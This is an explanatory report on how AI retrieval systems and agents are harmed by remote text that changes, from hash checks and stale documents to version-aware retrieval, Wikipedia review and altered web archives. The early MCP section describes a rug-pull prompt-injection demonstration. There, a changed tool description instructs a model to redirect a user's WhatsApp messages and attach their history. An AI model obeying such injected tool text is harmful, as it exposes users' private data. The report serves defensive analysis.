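Software for agents is often designed to depend on remote text in the same way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, each with a name and a written description, and the user's application passes the descriptions to the model. The user typically approves a tool once, when adding it. If the server later supplies a different description under the same name, the model reads the new one.

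Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull, a term used in *MCP Security Notification*, an early warning from the security company Invariant Labs. *ETDI* (2025) explains that an application may ask for new approval only when a tool's name or version changes, and the server's operator can alter the tool without changing either.

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrates a rug pull. Invariant Labs connected an AI application to a genuine server for WhatsApp messages and to its own server, which offered a fact-of-the-day tool. The tool's description was harmless on the first launch, but from the second launch it contained instructions that made the model redirect the user's WhatsApp messages and attach the user's message history. The user still had to confirm each message, but the confirmation box showed only a short greeting unless the user scrolled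 sideways. The attack did not require the model to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because the model had already read the tool's description.

That demonstration used 2025 software, and Invariant Labs gave no success rate. The underlying gap remained in March 2026, when *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reported that applications still didn't alert users to changed tool definitions.

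Harmless changes are far more common than attacks. According to *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in their servers' first versions and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest version. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared the published versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

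Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, though the search would have missed disguised ones. The registry keeps no record of tool descriptions, so the version comparison can't show whether any turned malicious after approval.

Users can at least expect an MCP tool's description to stay the same, but some agents are told to fetch new instructions regularly. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening. Its installation file for OpenClaw includes an instruction to download a page from the site whenever four hours have passed since the last check, and to follow the instructions on that page. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that users were relying on the site's owner never to abuse this and on nobody breaking in. ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons,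 flagged a Moltbook add-on for the same reason and noted that the agent also stores a key to its account.

OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so a check due every four hours happens at most about four and a half hours after the last one. If the agents' checks are spread evenly over time, a bad page left up for ten minutes would reach about 4% of them, and one left up for four and a half hours would reach every agent that keeps to the schedule. Neither Willison nor ClawHub reports that this has happened.

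Instructions of this kind can do more damage than a wrong fact. An agent that reads 400 mg on the dosing page may compare the figure with other sources, but it has no independent source to check an instruction page against, because only the site's owner can say what the current instructions are.

### What a matching hash proves

An operator can detect all of these changes with a hash. On the first reading of a text x, software computes and stores

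h = H(x)

where H is a function such as SHA-256. When it later fetches a text x′ from the same address, it accepts the text only if H(x′) = h. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same hash, so a match means that the two texts are identical.

This check would stop every attack described above. The buyer of a lapsed domain can't produce a new image that matches the old hash. Adding the holidays to Ash's constitution would have changed its hash, and the second description of the fact-of-the-day tool would not have matched the hash of the first. Willison recommends that applications show users the first description of a tool and alert them if it changes, and comparing hashes is an easy way to detect a change.

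However, a match doesn't show that the first text was true, or that anyone with authority had approved it. If Ash had stored a hash of the constitution on the first day, doing so would have kept out the holidays but also preserved a rulebook that its owner had never accepted. Kraishan suggests that applications record a server's host and the hash of its software when a user first connects, and warn the user if either changes. This approach, called trust on first use, doesn't protect someone who first connects after an attack.

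The software also has to compute the hash from the copy that somebody examined. Suppose a maintainer checks a collection of images in January but computes the hashes from a fresh download in December. If a domain changed hands in between, the hashes will match the new owner's images. The operator must also keep the hash where whoever controls the page can't replace it.

Software then has to check the hash, and often it doesn't. PubFig and FaceScrub both came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each and found that only one of the six checked them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six large collections added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought. Three collections that came out after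 the paper's first version still had no hashes.

Finally, a hash covers only the text that goes into it, so a tool's description can keep the same hash while the program behind it changes. *ProbeID* (2026) concludes that "a pinned version does not pin behavior". It sent fixed requests to 59 tools and repeated them 24 hours later. Four tools' answers differed by more than their usual variation, though three of those tools belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change from day to day.

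### The cost of exact matching

Carlini and colleagues measured how much data a strict hash check would discard by comparing a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with a 2023 download from the same addresses. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, so a strict check would have rejected 62% of the images still available and left a third of the original collection.

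Almost all of those rejections would have been false alarms. Websites resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash completely. If an attacker had bought 0.01% of the collection, or 330 images, the check would have rejected all 330, but also more than 5,000 harmlessly changed images for each of them. This may be acceptable for training, since a developer can often do without some of the images, but it is worse for a retrieval system that loses the only page with the answer.

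A looser check, such as a perceptual hash, would keep more images. It tolerates most harmless changes because it is meant to stay the same when a picture is resized or compressed. But attackers can also alter an image without changing its perceptual hash, and the researchers concluded that switching to one would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. The problem is even simpler with text. The true and false versions of the dosing page differ by a single zero, so any rule that accepts nearly identical text would accept the false dose.

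Exact matching takes much less work for short texts that rarely change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 entries in the MCP registry for 89 days. Each entry has a description of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that models read. In the last 30 days of the study, about two descriptions changed per day for every 1,000 entries. At that rate, someone who relied on 50 descriptions would have to review one change about every ten days.

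Bharti also tested a less intensive approach, rechecking only the entries that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% found only about 20% of the changed descriptions among entries already on record, because most entries that changed had no history of changes. Bharti recommends reviewing a description as soon as its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry to catch new entries.

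None of this suits the Moltbook page, which exists so that the site's owner can change it. A hash check would block every update until a person approved it, so the agent would no longer receive instructions automatically. An agent's owner who isn't willing to review the updates has to trust the site or stop fetching the page. Blocking an update also leaves the system with an old text, which can itself do harm.

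### Web pages and extracted text

Web pages are harder to check than images or descriptions because a page is assembled from many files. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested this on archived pages, which should be the easiest case because they are not supposed to change. They downloaded each of 16,627 pages from 17 web archives 39 times over about 14 months. Each time, they computed one hash for the whole page, including its images, style sheets and scripts.

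Only 11.55% of the pages gave the same hash every time. About 40% had already produced a different one by the second download, and 16% gave a new hash on all 39 occasions. The researchers traced many of the differences to harmless causes:

- A script on a US Fish and Wildlife Service page picked one of three banner photographs at random.
- Archives sometimes redirected a request for an image to a copy from another date.
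- One archive used an outside service that disguised email addresses differently on every visit.
- The Internet Archive sometimes fetched a missing image after someone requested the page, so looking at a page could change it.

Some of these problems come from the software that archives use to display old pages, so live pages wouldn't have them. But live pages have advertisements, visitor counts and lists of related articles, which change constantly. The finding that 88% of pages gave more than one hash is therefore a reason for caution about hashing whole pages, but it can't serve as an estimate for live ones.

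A retrieval system usually extracts a page's main text and gives the model a few passages from it, so an operator can hash the extracted text and ignore the banner photographs. No published test has measured how many false alarms this would remove on ordinary web pages, but Bharti's figures suggest it would help. Within 30 days, 11.9% of complete registry entries changed, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. Hashing the description alone would have avoided nearly three-quarters of the alarms.

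It would also have missed changes that matter. An entry can keep its description while its server moves to another host, as happened with some servers in Kraishan's census. Each choice of what to hash has a similar trade-off.

| Text or files in the hash | Harmless changes that cause an alarm | Harmful changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page with images and scripts | New layout, advertisements, random pictures | Few |
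| Extracted main text | Corrected spelling, a new "last updated" date | A dose shown only in an image |
| One passage | Rewording of that passage | A warning added elsewhere on the page |

Extraction also causes errors. The original software removed spaces at the ends of descriptions before hashing them. When Bharti recomputed the hashes without this step, 34 of 781 descriptions wrongly appeared to have changed. The problem could be larger for web pages, which are longer and messier than these descriptions. An update to the extraction program could alter the text from every site at once and set off an alarm for all of them. An operator can avoid this by also storing the original file and running the new program on both the old and new copies.

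It is safest to hash exactly the text the model receives. If the hash covers less, an attacker can put false text in the part it leaves out. For a wiki, the software can request the article's source text, which avoids most layout changes. For other pages, the operator should store the accepted text along with its hash, so that a reviewer can see that 40 mg on the dosing page has become 400 mg, and not only that something has changed.

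## Out-of-date references and the choice of version

Pinning a text prevents outsiders from correcting it as well as from damaging it. On the dosing page, the text stored at 09:00 kept the correct maximum of 40 mg through the bad edit. Suppose that two years later the regulator lowers the maximum to 20 mg. Editors update the live page that afternoon, but a system reading its stored copy still answers 40 mg. The copy still matches its hash, so no check fails.

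### Old and new passages side by side

A RAG system often retrieves the old fact together with the new one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the harm this does. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024, picked out sentences whose facts had changed, and used a language model to write a question about each change, with both the current and old answers. This gave them 96,124 questions, and they tested models on 10,000 of them.

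Each prompt included the current date and the date each passage was last changed, with an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table compares prompts that contained the current passage and two irrelevant ones with prompts that also contained one outdated passage.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
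|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the model's answer was "I don't know". Irrelevant passages had little effect, and even six of them lowered the largest model's score by less than a point. The outdated passage lowered scores by between 12 and 23 points, although the right answer was in the prompt and both passages had dates.

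Sorting the passages by date helped or hurt depending on the model and the order. Putting the newest first raised Llama 70B to 88% but cut Qwen to 41%, and putting the newest last had roughly the opposite effect. Favouring recent pages in the search cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the share with a relevant document from 87% to 70%.

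Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are less affected by text that is merely old. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 144 questions about changing facts, using fixed sets of pages. Adding outdated pages to the correct evidence lowered their scores by only 6 to 8 points. The questions differ from those in HoH, so the comparison is rough.

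Much of that improvement may come from models choosing the latest document. Hu and colleagues point out that this usually works in HoH's test, because almost every misleading document is older than the correct one. They therefore added newer pages that answered a slightly different question, for example about the United States when the user had asked about the world. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 70.8% with the correct evidence alone and 64.6% with outdated pages. It fell to 55.6% with the newer pages added, to 43.1% when the researchers also added invented claims and old claims under new dates, and to 34.0% when they hid the web addresses as well.

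Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. In the test with false pages, swapping the source domains lowered it by 23.6 points. A stale page on a respected host therefore has an advantage that its old date may not offset. Asking models to judge every document before answering raised accuracy against the false pages by about 15 points for two of the models, but lowered GLM's by the same amount.

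Retrieving more text can make a model worse at choosing between versions of a fact. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions about facts in an agent's memory. For 74 of the questions, the fact had both an old and a new value. On those 74, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 16.2% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), even though the text always included both values. On the 26 questions without a conflict, accuracy stayed above 90%.

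### An outdated document on its own

A pinned reference can be worse than any of these cases, because it may be the only text the model gets. Ouyang and colleagues found that models often gave the old answer with confidence when the system retrieved only outdated passages, but more often responded that they didn't know when it retrieved neither the old fact nor the new one.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, isolated this effect. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms, where official advice or doctrine had once been correct and had since changed. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent on deference to federal agencies. They counted only the harm that retrieval caused:

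P = (1/|E|) · Σ 1[answer with the old document ≠ current answer]

E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly with no document, and the bracket equals 1 if the old document makes the answer wrong. One outdated document made 30% of a Llama model's correct answers wrong and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures are based on just over 50 questions per model, but for each model the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

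An operator who pins a page probably wants the model to follow it, so the higher rates, measured with an instruction to do so, may be closer to practice. Across four open models and four fields, these rates ranged from 17% to 91%, lowest in software and highest in medicine. Better knowledge did not protect GPT-5.5 in a stress test, where an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

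The models could have used an expiry date if they had been given one. For 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid in one prompt and superseded in the other. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt gave the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-70B in 47. Llama-70B switched in all 50 when the prompt set out the dates in a table. Smaller models improved less.

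A document written while its advice was in force can't contain the date on which the advice would end. Someone has to keep checking the page and add that date to the stored record later, even though the operator pinned the page to avoid having to monitor it. Ranking by publication date is easier but less effective. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate but by little when they were missing, and wrong dates could favour the old document.

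### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws the findings, but copies made earlier don't change. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models about 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

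The models had no web access, so the result doesn't apply to tools that look papers up. The prompt may also have made them look worse than they are, because it called for answers based on the title and abstract, and many answers noted only that the text mentioned no retraction. Thelwall tested recognition, not citation, but a model that can't recognise a retracted paper can't reliably avoid citing it.

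Among tens of thousands of answers about full papers still in good standing, only 55 wrongly reported a retraction, an error rate of 0.11%. That comparison set happened to include three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED", and the models got eight of nine answers about those right. The models can read a retraction notice when the text includes one, but a copy stored before the retraction has no notice to read.

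An operator who stores papers would do better to check them regularly against a list of retractions than to rely on a model to read them closely. When Thelwall prompted the same models to judge whether published papers contained clear errors of method, they flagged most of the papers, and Gemma flagged nearly all of them.

### Retrieval by version

Version-aware retrieval keeps several versions of a page and chooses the one that fits the question. If version v was valid from s(v) until e(v), a question about time t should get the version for which

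s(v) ≤ t < e(v)

Under that rule, the system returns 40 mg when asked for last year's maximum dose and 20 mg when asked for today's. Ordinary RAG can't reliably do this because it gives near-identical versions of a page similar scores.

Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, give an example from PyTorch, a programming library for machine learning. Version 2.1 added a setting that version 2.0 lacks. Asked for that setting's default in version 2.0, ordinary search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven, because every later page discussed the setting. Their system works as follows:

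1. It labels each passage with its document and version, and puts the versions in order.
2. It compares each version with the next and stores every change as a separate record.
3. When a question arrives, a language model works out which document and version it concerns, and whether it asks about content, a list of versions or a change.
4. For a question about content, the system searches only passages with the right label. For a question about a change, it searches the stored changes.

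The stored changes matter because often no page lists them. A feature can be in the manual for version 3.13 and missing from the one for 3.12 without either manual including the version in which it was added.

Ordinary RAG correctly answered 40.5% of 869 questions about software documentation, and VersionRAG answered 94.4%, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the answers. A simple filter on document and version labels reached 85.5%, so an operator can get most of the gain without VersionRAG's more elaborate parts. On 547 questions about dated versions of five British Acts of Parliament, ordinary RAG scored 24.5% and VersionRAG 74.8%.

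A language model wrote the questions. Most of them required knowledge of versions, so the gain on ordinary traffic would be smaller. Two annotators checked 120 of the reference answers and found two wrong and two partly correct.

Missing versions made the answers less precise but not much less accurate. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, the system identified the exact version in which a change appeared 19.6% of the time, down from 82.2%. It still placed 85% of changes between the right pair of remaining versions. In the same way, an operator with monthly snapshots can date most changes to within a month.

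VersionRAG selects versions by their labels. This can find the version for a given date when the labels are dates, as they are for laws, but it can't identify which software release was current last summer. Publication order isn't reliable either, since Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

The method also assumes that every version was correct while it was current. The 400 mg version of the dosing page was current from 10:00 to 12:30, so the rule above would select it for a question about 11:00 that day. A rejected revision was never valid, so the operator has to remove it from the sequence instead of giving it an end date.

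### Reviewed revisions

Some wikis have people check revisions before readers see them. Flagged Revisions, an extension to Wikipedia's software, shows readers the latest revision that a trusted editor has approved, even if newer ones exist. Edits by trusted users are approved automatically, and other edits wait until a reviewer accepts or reverts them. Readers would not have seen a stranger's change to 400 mg unless a reviewer accepted it, but they would have seen it at once if a trusted editor had made it.

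German Wikipedia adopted the system in 2008 and, after a year's trial, voted 905 to 362 to keep it. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) reports that it spread to 25 language editions and greatly reduced the vandalism that readers saw. Many editors feared that it would drive newcomers away, though the evidence that it did is weak. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017, and *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) attributes the decision to technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain it. English Wikipedia uses a reduced form called pending changes, which administrators switch on for selected articles.

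The drawback of review is delay, which varies widely between edits. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) reports a median wait of 29 minutes and an average of 26 hours 42 minutes for edits by people who weren't logged in. One edit in 20 waited more than three and a half days. At that time, 7,579 of the 2.9 million articles had edits awaiting review.

Approval also does not guarantee that a page is accurate or up to date. German Wikipedia describes the review as a spot check, so a wrong dose may well get through. A revision that a reviewer approved in 2019 keeps its approval if the facts change and nobody edits the page.

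### Signals in Wikimedia's commercial feeds

AI companies that buy Wikimedia's feeds don't automatically get the version that German readers see. The real-time feed delivers the latest revision after every edit, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary*. Each record includes the revert-risk score and several other signals.

| Signal | What it indicates | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
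| Flagged as stable | Reviewers have approved the revision | Useful only on wikis that review revisions |
| Revert risk | Probability that editors will undo the edit | An estimate, and often high for ordinary edits |
| Reference need and reference risk | Missing citations and doubtful sources | Not available for Wikidata |
| Maintenance tags | Number of editors' notes asking for citations, clarity, balance or an update | English Wikipedia only at launch |
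| Protection | Which users may edit the page | Rules differ between languages |
| Watchers | How many users follow the page | They may not check every edit |
| Editor's record | Account age, number of edits and user groups | A trusted editor can still be wrong |

The feeds leave out most empty fields, so a missing approval flag doesn't necessarily mean that a review failed. The experimental version, which splits articles into machine-readable parts, omits protection status and the number of watchers. A developer who chooses it for convenience has to request those signals separately.

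Revert risk replaced the older ORES scores in the feeds. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, built with data from 47 languages, that was more accurate than ORES and less biased against some groups of contributors.

Nearly all of these signals help a customer judge a new edit. Only the count of update notes directly concerns outdated text, and it depends on an editor having noticed the problem. The feeds are therefore more useful for keeping out bad changes than for finding text that needs updating. Wikimedia Enterprise also cautions that a single revision can't establish much trust, even from the most trusted editor, and that trust in an edit grows only as later revisions leave it in place.

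### How long to wait

That caution suggests extending the hold proposed for snapshots to every page a system reads. The system serves only revisions that have stood for d days, and applies reversions at once. Suppose that a page gets λ bad edits a day and that each lasts T days before an editor reverts it. If T is less than d, the system never serves the edit, and otherwise it serves it for T − d days. The expected share of time on a bad edit is therefore

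λ · E[max(T − d, 0)]

where E stands for the average. The wait also holds back genuine corrections. If they arrive at a rate of μ a day, the system is behind on one for about μ · d of the time, or slightly less when long waits overlap.

In this invented example, a page gets one bad edit every 100 days (λ = 0.01) and one genuine correction every 50 days (μ = 0.02). Of the bad edits, 90% last an hour and 10% last ten days, so the average bad edit lasts 0.9 × 1/24 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.04 days. A system that uses each new version without waiting therefore gets a wrong page about 1.04% of the time.

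| Wait | Bad edits served per 1,000 days | Time on a bad edit | Time behind on a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.04% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1.00% | 0.08% |
| 1 day | 1 | 0.90% | 2% |
| 5 days | 1 | 0.50% | 10% |
| 10 days | 0 | 0% | 20% |

Waiting a day cuts the number of bad edits served to a tenth, but it reduces the share of time spent serving a bad edit only from 1.04% to 0.90%, because nearly all of that time comes from the few edits that nobody notices for ten days. The wait also leaves the system without an available correction 2% of the time. A one-hour wait would stop the same brief vandalism while delaying corrections only a twenty-fourth as long.

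The best wait depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an hour on a bad edit is r times as harmful as an hour behind on a correction, a longer wait pays only while

r · λ · P(T > d) > μ

where P(T > d) is the share of bad edits that outlast the wait. With these inputs, the best choice is no wait if r is below 2, one hour if r is between 2 and 20, and ten days if r is above 20. A one-day wait is never best, though different reversion times could make it so. Real times are more spread out, as the measurements from English Wikipedia show, so each extra hour of waiting would catch a few more edits.

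For a page about a celebrity, r may be high, since an invented crime is much worse than an old list of films. For the dosing page it could be close to 1. A reader who gets 40 mg because the system is holding back the reduction to 20 mg may be in as much danger as one who gets a vandal's figure.

The formula overstates the benefit when editors repair an error without restoring the exact old text, because the system then waits d days before accepting the repair too. In the example, if editors repaired all the ten-day errors this way, a one-day wait would only shift each error by a day, and the system would spend 1.00% of the time on a bad edit instead of 0.90%. A page that people edit every hour never has a revision that stays current for a day, so on busy pages the system has to measure how long the passage has survived.

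Under human review, an edit waits until someone has checked it instead of for a fixed time. If every correction waited German Wikipedia's average of 26 hours 42 minutes, then with the same invented μ, a system would be behind on a correction about 2.2% of the time, slightly more than with the one-day rule. But corrections by trusted editors don't have to wait, and a reviewer may reject an error that would otherwise have stood for ten days. For a figure as important as a maximum dose, the operator should also have someone compare it with the regulator's current label on a fixed schedule.

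## Mirrors, archives and documentation services

The regulator's current drug label is the best source for checking a dose, but an AI system can't always open it. The site hosting the label may block the system, charge for access or no longer exist. The system may then read a copy on a mirror, in a web archive or in a documentation service, and whoever hosts the copy can change it without changing the original.

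### Why systems read copies

Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, so AI systems look for the same material elsewhere. In CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), journalists asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, to summarise an article from PCMag, whose owner is suing OpenAI. Atlas assembled a summary from tweets, syndicated versions and citations in other outlets.

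Paywalls have a similar effect. Tom's Guide's *AI chatbots are changing how we access paywalled news* reports June 2025 tests by the researcher Henk van Ess, in which chatbots accurately summarised paywalled stories in up to half of cases. They did best when other sites had already discussed or excerpted the story. Van Ess also documented ChatGPT retrieving a whole *Economist* article through archive.today, a site that saves copies of web pages on request.

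Sometimes only a copy of a page is left. TechCentral.ie cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from a decade ago have disappeared. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public web archive, has saved copies of roughly 15% of those.

The Internet Archive is also losing access to news sites, because publishers want to stop AI companies from reading their articles there. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* counts at least 241 news organisations in nine countries that restrict its crawlers. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block the crawler most often used for the Wayback Machine. Anyone who needs an old article may then turn to an archive that ignores such blocks and has no outside oversight.

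Documentation services collect the manuals of many software libraries (packages of ready-made code) and pass the relevant pages to a coding assistant, mainly to save it a web search.

A copy inherits the original's reputation because it has the same publisher's name, headline and text. An address in the Wayback Machine also contains the original address. But the copy's operator controls what appears under the publisher's name. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) demonstrates this with a private archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback". The archive captured a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels in July 2017, and by October the same capture showed different content.

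### The archive.today case

English Wikipedia editors often add a link to a saved copy when a source goes offline. By early 2026, about 695,000 of those links, on around 400,000 pages, led to archive.today, whose operator is anonymous.

In January 2026 the operator of Archive.today began using visitors' browsers to try to overload a blog with traffic. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had written in 2023 about who might be behind the archive. According to heise's *Archive.today*, code on the archive's CAPTCHA page made each visitor's browser send a request to the blog every 300 milliseconds.

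Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* reports that Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February. Some wanted links to archive.today removed because Wikipedia shouldn't send readers to a site that misuses their computers. The main argument for keeping the links was that many sources had no other saved copy, so readers would be unable to check the claims that relied on those sources. *archive today is directing a ddos attack against my blog*, an online discussion thread, adds the argument that the service was harder to censor than some other archives. heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that defenders also valued its ability to get around paywalls.

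As a compromise, several editors proposed a tool that would fetch the saved pages, strip out the code and keep the results on Wikipedia's own platform. That would have protected both the blog and the sources, provided that the saved text was genuine.

On 18 February editors found evidence that some of the archive's captures had been altered. The operator had used the name "Nora" in the dispute. According to Wikipedia's article on the archive, "Jani Patokallio" had replaced "Nora" in captures of a blog post connected with that name, even in the boxes that show who is commenting. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* explains that this made Patokallio appear to have written comments there. Somebody later reversed the changes, but the evidence survived because an editor had already posted links to copies of the altered pages in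 another archive.

The discovery meant the compromise would not work, because a tool that strips out code would still have copied the false name. It also weakened the argument from verifiability. A saved page supports a citation only if it shows what the publisher wrote, and readers could no longer assume that it did. The discussion, in which more than 200 editors took part, closed on 20 February with a decision to stop using the service, remove its links and eventually block new ones. The attack on the blog was also a reason for the decision, so the decision doesn't show what editors would have done about the altered captures alone.

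Editors found alterations in only a few of archive.today's hundreds of millions of pages, so a capture picked at random is almost certainly faithful. This partly supports one editor's objection that Wikipedia was condemning the whole archive over a single episode in unusual circumstances. But the alterations concerned a person the operator was fighting with, and outsiders don't know which pages the operator might care about next. An AI system that uses the archive for an old football result will probably get the right score, but it shouldn't use the archive for anything about the operator or the operator's critics.

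Editors can replace a link with the original page if it is still online, a copy in another archive, or a source that needs no archive, such as a printed book. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that 15% of the links, or about 104,000, are irreplaceable. French Wikipedia also blocked the site, but an administrator refused to block it on all Wikimedia projects without a wider discussion. A system that follows citations from other language editions may therefore still reach it.

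Despite the similar names, archive.today has no connection with the Internet Archive (archive.org). The Internet Archive is a US nonprofit with a public staff, and an identifiable operator has more to lose by altering a capture. Outsiders have still managed to change how pages appear in its Wayback Machine. According to *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018), the Internet Archive let website owners request the removal of pages, while archive.today responded only to copyright complaints, and not consistently.

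### How outsiders can alter an archived page

When someone views a capture, the archive reassembles the page from its many files, a process called replay. New material can get into an old page if a file is missing from the archive or if code in the saved page still runs.

In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in 2017 that outsiders could change what visitors to an archived page saw without altering the archive's stored record. They used a Reuters page that the Wayback Machine had captured in 2011 and that relied on a domain nobody owned any more. They bought the domain and changed the headlines and images that every visitor to that capture saw, then switched the changes off. In response, the Internet Archive began telling browsers not to load outside material into a capture and added a feature that shows when it saved each part of a page.

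Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, a paper for the security conference CCS, that publishers can deliberately exploit replay. They set up their own websites, had eight archives save at least 195 pages each, and studied how the archives fetched and replayed them. They then tested two abilities that a dishonest publisher might want.

The first was changing a page after its capture. This worked in seven of the eight archives, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, a service run by Harvard's law library for lasting citations, because code in the saved page kept running during replay and fetched newer content. The exception was Archive.today, which removes all working code from the pages it saves.

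The second was deceiving the archive during the capture, which worked in all eight archives. A publisher can recognise an archive's crawler and use cloaking to give it a different page. The Wayback Machine used 19 crawler addresses, and the researchers had seen all of them after saving 21 pages. Archive.today was harder to recognise because it used 47 addresses and new ones were still appearing. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a publisher could combine the two abilities by keeping its pages out of archives it can't control, so that readers have to use one where it can still change the text.

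Wikipedia's editors later found altered captures in the archive that had best resisted outsiders. An archive's protections against publishers do not stop its own operator from changing what it stores.

Kirchner and colleagues reported the problems in April 2025, and seven archives replied. Perma.cc has since released fixes, so the results describe the archives in early 2025 and may overstate the present danger. The tests also covered only what people see in a browser, not AI systems. Changes made after capture depend on code that runs when someone views the page, so they should not affect a retrieval tool that reads only the stored text, but they might affect one that opens the page in a full browser. Deception during capture would affect both tools, because the false text is in the stored file. DSHR's Blog's *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) recommends relying on the stored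 source rather than the page's appearance for anything critical, advice that suits AI systems as well as courts.

### The Russian Wikipedia fork

Some operators openly change the pages they copy. In June 2023, Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki as a fork of Russian Wikipedia, a full copy with its own editors. They revise the copied articles to comply with Russian law.

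Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, a peer-reviewed study for the conference ICWSM, compared the two encyclopedias:

1. They took the article titles in Russian Wikipedia's dump of June 2023 and looked up each title in the fork.
2. They checked whether the fork's latest revision also appeared in Russian Wikipedia's edit history. If it didn't, the fork's editors had changed the article.
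3. For each changed article, they found the last revision that the two sites shared and compared it with the fork's latest text.
4. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarised the changes, and the researchers used software to group similar summaries.

Of 1,925,452 pages, 33,664 (1.75%) had changed and another 0.92% were unavailable. The wording had changed in only 0.96% of pages, and the other changed pages differed in things such as references, images and labels. But the changed articles accounted for about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and those with new wording accounted for 9.6%, ten times their share of the pages.

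| Subject of the change | Share of the changed articles that the researchers classified |
|---|---|
| Territory, mainly occupied places moved from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
| Templates and other page metadata | 18.2% |
| Labels for places, culture and age limits | 11.8% |
| Terms for the war, such as "invasion" | 11.2% |
| Removal of notices urging editors to take care | 10.4% |
| Sanctions | 8.2% |
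| Russian legal labels on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

Changes to territory, war terms and sanctions make up about 44% of the total. The fork's editors had changed 77.5% of pages linked to both Ukraine and Russia. They also often added Russian government sources and deleted Ukrainian government ones.

The shares in the table are approximate, because GPT-4o-mini both sorted the changes into categories and checked the sorting. In that check, 92% of the changes fitted their category after corrections. The data cover only May to September 2023 and leave out articles written for the fork, so they probably understate how much the fork differs now.

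A spot check could easily miss these changes, because the fork was a faithful mirror for most subjects. If someone compared 50 articles chosen at random, there would be a 62% chance that none had new wording. An operator vetting a copy should therefore compare the articles that people have a reason to change, along with a random sample.

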